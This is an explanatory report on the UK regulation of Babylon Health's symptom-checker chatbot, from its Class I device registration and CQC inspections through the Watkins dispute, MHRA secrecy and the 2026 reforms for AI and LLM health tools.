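Babylon's critics blamed the device rules. An article in Pulse objected that Class I required no outside validation. A company could therefore test its own product, publicise the result and describe its registration as certification, as Babylon had done.

The critics were right that the symptom checker had no outside assessment, but Babylon still had to carry out a clinical evaluation. If the symptom checker had been a Class IIa device, a notified body would have reviewed it and might well have accepted weaker evidence than a randomised trial.

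Mobasher Butt, Babylon's medical director, told Forsdick that randomised trials were too slow for software that changed so quickly, and that their results would be out of date by publication. He called Babylon's approach "incredibly robust", with several stages of testing by internal and external clinicians. His objection to trials has some merit, but it does not rule out quicker studies of real patients using the app. In December 2019 Babylon told Undark that it met or exceeded the regulations wherever its technology was in use, though in the UK this depended on whether it had chosen the right device class.

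The checker's small print disclaimed any diagnosis, and on that basis Class I was defensible. But Babylon's promotion also counted towards the classification, and Parsa's comparison with "top-rated practising clinicians" comes very close to the kind of claim that the MHRA's appendix on symptom checkers places in Class IIa. Telling a lay user that nine in ten people with his symptoms are having a panic attack also comes close to a direct diagnosis.

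Babylon could answer that the MHRA had added symptom checkers to its guidance only that month. The surviving appendix is a later edition. Babylon could also say that its claims concerned an unreleased model, but that argument would no longer hold once it put the model in the app.

On balance, Babylon's claims for the checker did not fit the class it had chosen. It could have stayed in Class I and stopped comparing its software with doctors, or kept the comparison and sought outside assessment. No regulator or court publicly ruled on this in those years. The checker later moved up two classes under newer EU rules. eMed's *Symptom Checker (‘Triage’)* (2022), the instructions for the checker, describes it as a Class IIb device but still says that it does not give a diagnosis.

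### The CQC ratings of 2019

The CQC had missed an early chance to inspect GP at Hand's digital service. Its inspectors visited the Fulham practice on 21 November 2017, the month the service launched, but only to check that it had fixed faults from an inspection in April 2016. They confirmed that it now had a defibrillator, a fire alarm and new waiting-room chairs. They did not give the practice a new rating, so it kept the overall Good it had earned as an ordinary surgery in 2016 while tens of thousands of patients joined by app.

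The CQC carried out its first full inspection of the new model on 30 and 31 January 2019, when the practice had about 43,000 patients, and published its report in May. It rated GP at Hand Good overall and found no breaches, but gave it Requires Improvement for effectiveness because too few patients were getting childhood immunisations and cervical screening. The inspectors also told the practice to set up a system for following up patients with particularly worrying symptoms, and to check that patients it referred urgently were followed up.

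In the background section of the report, the inspectors wrote that the symptom checker "does not triage patients", because patients did not have to use it before seeing a GP. This is true if triage means controlling access to doctors, but hard to accept in the ordinary sense of the word, since the checker told people whether to call an ambulance, see a GP or look after themselves. Babylon's researchers called their version the "Triage and Diagnostic System", and by 2022 the product's registered name was "Triage". The inspectors recorded its Class I registration but reported no test of its advice.

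Matt Noble, Babylon's medical director for UK clinical services, told Pulse that the rating was "independent confirmation" that the practice was operating safely. That was a fair reading for the GPs, but it did not apply to the chatbot.

The CQC inspected Babylon's own consultation service separately on 7 February 2019 to follow up the 2017 breach. It found that the company had dealt with the problems and was meeting the regulations under all five headings. It still wanted better written information for patients prescribed medicines outside their licence, and a way of knowing where patients were in case they needed emergency help. The letter introducing the report came from Steve Field, the chief inspector whom Babylon had accused of an appearance of bias.

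That report did not include ratings. The CQC first rated the service in a report of 4 December 2019, giving it Good overall and Outstanding for leadership. Digital Health links these ratings to the February inspection, but the CQC had already reported on that visit, so the December report probably followed a separate inspection later in the year.

Babylon had made substantial improvements. It now reviewed prescribing daily, weekly, fortnightly and monthly, and its doctors could prescribe only from a list of medicines it had assessed for risk. At every consultation, they asked the patient for permission to inform their NHS GP. Only 57% of patients who received a prescription agreed, so many GPs still did not learn what Babylon had prescribed. The inspectors also found inconsistencies in clinical records.

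On 6 July 2023 the CQC reviewed the data it held on GP at Hand and found no evidence that it needed to reassess the practice's 2019 rating, which was based on an inspection more than four years earlier.

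## The MHRA's reply and the rules for symptom checkers, 2020 to 2026

David Watkins, a cancer consultant, identified himself as the person behind the @DrMurphy11 account on 24 February 2020 at a Royal Society of Medicine conference on AI and digital health. He told the audience that the chatbot still had "fundamental flaws", according to Digital Health's *Babylon Health tries to rubbish noted Twitter critic as ‘troll’* (2020). Keith Grimes, Babylon's clinical AI and innovation director, called the findings "old news", and some of the audience booed him.

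The MHRA replied in August 2019 to concerns Watkins had raised privately that February. But in Pulse's *Babylon launches ‘troll’ attack on doctor who tested AI app*, he said he felt that nobody was taking the steps needed to protect patients. He also appeared on the BBC's Newsnight, where Grimes said the chatbot gave out "safe information". MedCity News described one of Watkins's examples, a 67-year-old smoker with central chest pain. The chatbot suggested gastritis or a sickle cell crisis, a complication of an inherited blood disorder.

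### Twenty errors in 2,400 tests

Babylon responded with a statement of more than 700 words, in which it called Watkins a "troll" and accused him of "over 6,000 misleading attacks". It also published figures on his use of the app, saying he had spent hundreds of hours running 2,400 tests and had complained about fewer than 100 of the results. Babylon said a panel of clinicians had reviewed those complaints and found 20 genuine errors, which the company had corrected. It did not tell MedCity News which errors they were.

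The twenty errors are 0.8% of the 2,400 tests but more than a fifth of the flagged results, which numbered fewer than 100. Neither figure is an error rate for real patients, though Babylon's supporters could quote the lower one and its critics the higher.

Watkins told Pulse that he had entered red-flag symptoms and common problems such as colds, chest pain and breathlessness, but real users would enter a different mix. The 0.8% is the error rate in his tests only if the chatbot was right in all of the 2,300 or so he did not complain about, and Babylon did not say that anyone had checked those. The higher figure covers only answers that Watkins, a doctor, already thought were wrong, so it mainly measures how often the panel agreed with him. To find an error rate for patients, researchers would need a representative sample of users and a reliable diagnosis to compare with each answer.

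Even if the lower figure did apply to patients, it would not be much of a defence. Babylon said people had used its AI "millions of times", and a rate of 0.8% would mean about 8,000 errors per million uses. The company also said "not one single patient" had reported harm, but this is weak evidence because patients have to realise the software was wrong before they can report it.

Babylon challenged Watkins to publish all his tests for independent analysis. This was a reasonable request, although the company had not published the 20 errors either. Several people, including the GP Margaret McCartney, were more troubled that a health company had released details of one user's activity. Lovett reports in *Chatbot Babylon fires back at Twitter critic by publicly analyzing his search data* that Babylon defended itself by saying that the figures were non-personal statistics, that the large number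 of tests showed the cases were hypothetical, and that it would never publish a genuine patient's data. Watkins found the statement "mildly threatening" and asked how Babylon's own staff could speak up after seeing it.

### The CQC's triage pilot

A month before this row, the CQC had recommended the kind of test that could have settled it. The recommendation came from its first "regulatory sandbox", in which it worked with companies and patients to decide how to regulate digital triage, a new type of service. NHS Providers' *‘Sandboxing’ innovations will help inform digital transformation* (2020) welcomed the CQC's report on the sandbox on 23 January.

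The CQC found that product regulators were not fully testing these tools and that there was "great variation in their clinical performance", according to Patient Safety Learning's *CQC calls for NHSE to publish safety test of triage apps* (2020). It wanted national bodies to count both the people a tool had alarmed unnecessarily and those whose illness it had missed. The CQC also argued that a standard test of triage algorithms would help the NHS choose between products. Such a test would use the same cases for every company, so neither companies nor critics could choose the cases used to calculate error rates.

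The pilot was small, with six technology suppliers, and the CQC could only recommend changes to other bodies. It suggested bringing back an accreditation scheme like the one the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) had run. It also wanted clinicians to be able to overrule a tool's advice. According to Pulse, the CQC suspected that patients "are not clear about what they are using". Rupert Spiegelberg, chief executive of the video consultation supplier DoctorLink, said he would like an independent audit of all medical apps.

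### The letter of 4 December 2020

Watkins met the MHRA in October 2020. On 4 December, Duncan McPherson, the agency's clinical director for devices, and Johan Ordish, its head of software-related device technologies, wrote to him that his concerns were "all valid and ones that we share". The letter became public on 4 March 2021, when Carding (2021) reported it in HSJ. Patient Safety Learning (2021) summarised that report, and *Regulator has concerns over symptom checker app* (Lintern, 2021) quoted the letter at greater length two days later.

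The officials agreed with Watkins about more than the chatbot's accuracy. MedCity News' *Babylon continues buying spree with another California-based practice* reports that he had raised three matters at the meeting: the safety of the chatbot, Babylon's promotional claims for its AI, and a 2020 data breach that let an app user see other patients' video consultations. The officials wrote that "several aspects" fell outside the MHRA's existing remit. The breach was presumably one of them, because the Information Commissioner enforces data protection law. The officials did not say that Babylon had broken the device rules, but they said some of the issues might matter for the new UK regulations the agency was developing. They added that they could not discuss any specific investigation for confidentiality reasons and that they would act if necessary.

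Babylon told The Independent that it did not believe the MHRA had made any public statement about its product's safety or compliance, "nor has it imposed any regulatory penalties". This was consistent with the letter, which was private and imposed no penalties. The company added that it was applying to have the symptom checker certified under European rules, although Brexit meant it no longer had to.

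A later account, LSE's *Future of NHS health research*, states that by late 2020 Babylon had announced that the MHRA was reclassifying its products and investigating its governance. This is hard to reconcile with Babylon's statement to MedCity News in 2021 that the MHRA had never notified it of any regulatory action. The story more likely came from the company's own application for European certification.

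### Why the MHRA said so little

Six days after HSJ's report, someone used the Freedom of Information Act to ask the MHRA for doctors' correspondence about Babylon since March 2019 and the agency's replies. The MHRA refused in *Freedom of Information request about Babylon Health correspondence (FOI 21/248)* (2021), citing two laws. Section 44 of the Freedom of Information Act exempts information that another law forbids a public body to release. Section 237 of the Enterprise Act 2002 forbids the release of information that a regulator receives through its work about the affairs of a business that still exists.

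The section 44 exemption is absolute, so the MHRA did not have to weigh the public interest in knowing whether a widely used symptom checker was safe. When MedCity News asked whether the MHRA had contacted Babylon, the agency again cited confidentiality.

The CQC had to publish what it found about Babylon's doctors, but if the MHRA investigated the chatbot, it could not release its correspondence, even to the doctor who had complained. Babylon could therefore point out that the MHRA had not publicly criticised it, and outsiders could not tell whether the MHRA had found any problems. The MHRA could still issue safety warnings about a device, but it might never issue one if the company quietly fixed the error.

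According to the refusal, Babylon "continues to exist", which was true in May 2021. That argument would be harder to make after the company collapsed in 2023, although the sale of its UK businesses to eMed complicates the question.

### The rule that Britain did not adopt

Officials had expected European law to deal with symptom checkers. The MHRA warned at the start of its 2016 guidance that new EU regulations might change the classes for software, and the EU's Medical Devices Regulation of 2017 changed them. Under its Rule 11, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least Class IIa, and is in a higher class if a wrong decision could cause serious harm or death. Few symptom checkers could stay in Class I under that rule.

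The regulation was due to apply from May 2020, but the EU postponed it for a year because of the pandemic. By May 2021 the Brexit transition period had ended, and Great Britain kept its older rules. Northern Ireland follows the EU regulation. A company could therefore need an outside assessment to sell a chatbot in Northern Ireland but not to sell the same one in Great Britain.

Some reporting misstated how Babylon's software was regulated. Lintern wrote that the abandoned rules "would have seen" software like Babylon's classed as a medical device, which implied that it was not one already, but it was registered as a Class I device. The EU regulation would have put it in a higher class and required an independent body to assess it. In 2020, MedCity News overstated the regulation of the chatbot by describing it as "approved" in Class I, since no regulator approves Class I software before sale.

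### What the MHRA's guidance covers

The MHRA's guidance on symptom checkers is a single page, Appendix 1 of its guidance on software. It applies to programs into which members of the public type their symptoms for an algorithm to match with conditions. Whether such a program is a device depends mostly on what it shows the user:

| What the user sees | The MHRA's view |
|---|---|
| Reference information about the conditions listed | Unlikely to be a device |
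| Every condition that fits the symptoms, in alphabetical order | Unlikely to be a device |
| Only advice on where to go, such as a GP or A&E | Unlikely to be a device |
| Some of the matching conditions, or how likely each one is | May be a device |
| Conditions filtered by severity, probability or red flags | May be a device |
| Recommended treatment, such as first aid | May be a device |

For a program that is a device, the "direct diagnosis" test then decides between Class I and Class IIa.

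Suppose two chatbots make the same calculation about a man with chest pain. One shows him a ranked list of causes and tells him to go to A&E, while the other gives only the advice. Under the third row, the first may be a device and the second probably is not, although wrong advice about A&E could kill him in either case. A maker can therefore reduce the likelihood of regulation by telling its users less. Babylon did not have this option while its chatbot named possible conditions.

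The appendix is more recent than most of the dispute. On 4 June 2020 the MHRA published a new edition of its guidance, with new or expanded interpretation of symptom checkers, according to CMS's *MHRA releases updated guidance on medical device software and apps*. This is probably the edition listed on the guidance's home page, *Medical devices* (2014), as clarifying "direct diagnosis" and adding words suggesting that software is a device. The page was last updated on 1 July 2023, and that version was still current on 5 December 2026.

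If the clarification dates from June 2020, the legal gap was smaller than the letter to Watkins suggests, because the MHRA already had a published test that could put a chatbot in Class IIa based on its maker's claims. Babylon's statement about Watkins ended with a footnote that its AI tools "do not provide a medical diagnosis", but the company had also compared its AI with doctors. The MHRA could have argued for the higher class under its existing rules. The public was not told whether it tried, because of the Enterprise Act.

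### The law in December 2026

The government began consulting on new device regulations in 2021 and in June 2022 promised significant changes. The main part in force so far covers devices already on sale. Since 16 June 2025, manufacturers in Great Britain have had to keep a plan for monitoring their products, investigate serious incidents and tell the MHRA what they concluded. They must also report a significant rise in incidents that would not need reporting individually, according to the MHRA's summary of the law, *Information on how AI is used in Health and the Current Regulatory Frameworks* (2025).

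The duty to report trends suits software, which can give many people the same bad answer. But it may not have brought Watkins's findings to the MHRA any sooner, because he tested with imaginary patients. Manufacturers also still do the monitoring, and can still put low-risk devices on the market on the basis of their own declarations.

Reclassification has taken longer. In March 2026 the MHRA promised, in *Implementation of the future regulations*, legislation that year to change the classes of several types of device. It would also require manufacturers' claims to match their statement of intended purpose. This could have mattered a great deal for Babylon, whose publicity implied a diagnostic ability that its small print disclaimed.

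The MHRA has published the draft Medical Devices (Amendment) Regulations 2026, which have new provisions on classification, claims and software. The law firm Latham & Watkins notes that the classification rules expressly address software (*MHRA publishes draft amendment to the UK medical devices regulations*). From 11 May to 19 June, the MHRA asked manufacturers, hospitals and patients what the changes would cost them (*Questionnaire on the Impacts of The Medical Devices (Amendment) Regulations 2026*, 2026). Another law firm, Hogan Lovells, expected the draft to be adopted in late 2026 (*UK medical devices reform*). It had probably not taken effect by early December, since the MHRA's guidance still applied the old test for symptom checkers.

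British law may also come closer to the EU's through the European CE mark. Great Britain accepts devices with the mark under temporary arrangements, and between February and April 2026 the MHRA consulted on making this permanent. A symptom checker certified under the stricter EU rules could then stay on sale in Britain. But a company that wanted only British customers could still use the easier Class I route until the classes change.

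### The national commission

In September 2025 the MHRA set up an independent National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare. Its call for evidence drew 761 responses, and 73% of respondents did not think the current rules were enough to ensure safety and performance, as HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026) reports. People who answer such calls tend to have strong views, so the 73% figure is a poor guide to general opinion.

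The commission published its recommendations on 10 September 2026. The MHRA's press release, *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026), compares the main proposal to a learner driver's L-plates. A new AI model would first be used under close supervision and tight limits, and its maker would get fuller authorisation once the model had proved safe in practice. Monitoring would continue for as long as the device was in use. The commission also wanted stronger enforcement powers for the MHRA.

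Another recommendation, directly relevant to the secrecy of 2021, is that members of the public should be able to look up the safety of a specific AI device, including any adverse incidents. With such a register, a patient could have seen reports about Babylon's chatbot without relying on a doctor's Twitter account. How much they would have learned depends on whether the register includes faults found by testers as well as injuries to patients.

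The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October, according to *UK Regulator MHRA Takes AI and MedTech Agenda to AdvaMed 2026* (2026). Accepting them does not change the law. In September ministers had added amendments to the Health Bill to support information sharing and a future licensing regime for medical devices (Healthcare Today, *MHRA regulatory reform amendments tabled*, 2026), but such a regime would still need detailed rules.

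### Chatbots that nobody sells as medical

Babylon built its chatbot for medicine, but many people now ask the same questions of general chatbots based on large language models, which produce text by predicting the next word. The MHRA's 2025 summary cites a survey in which just under one in ten people named such chatbots as their most-used source of health and care information.

The MHRA set out its position in *Large Language Models and software as a medical device* (2023). A general-purpose model is unlikely to be a medical device if its developer makes no medical claims for it. A model that a company develops, adapts or promotes for medical purposes probably is one, and must meet the same requirements as other devices. Meeting them can be difficult for a company that builds on someone else's model, because it may not have records of how that model was developed.

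The distinction follows from the principle that a product is classified by the purpose its maker intends. The principle works well enough when software does only what its maker designed it to do. A general chatbot will discuss chest pain with anyone who asks, and may name a likely cause more readily than Babylon's checker did, even if its maker never offered it for that use.

The MHRA has been examining this problem in the AI Airlock, a programme in which it studies real products with their makers and other experts. A workshop in February 2025 dealt with hallucination, the tendency of language models to make things up. Another considered intended purpose, and according to its report, "the manufacturer’s intent does not always determine the LLM’s output", especially without guardrails. These workshops help the agency write better rules but place no duties on companies outside the programme.

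In Digital Health's *One in four UK patients using AI and social media for health info*, Ed Middleton, the MHRA's director of strategy, advises the public that chatbots like ChatGPT can help with general information but "should not replace advice from a healthcare professional". The law has more effect on products sold as medical. In January 2026 OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT Health, which gives advice based on a person's medical records, would not be available in Britain until it had dealt with further compliance requirements. Pye (2026) explains in *ChatGPT Health likely to be regulated as 'medical device' in the UK* that it would probably count as a medical device. British users could still describe symptoms such as chest pain to the ordinary version of ChatGPT.
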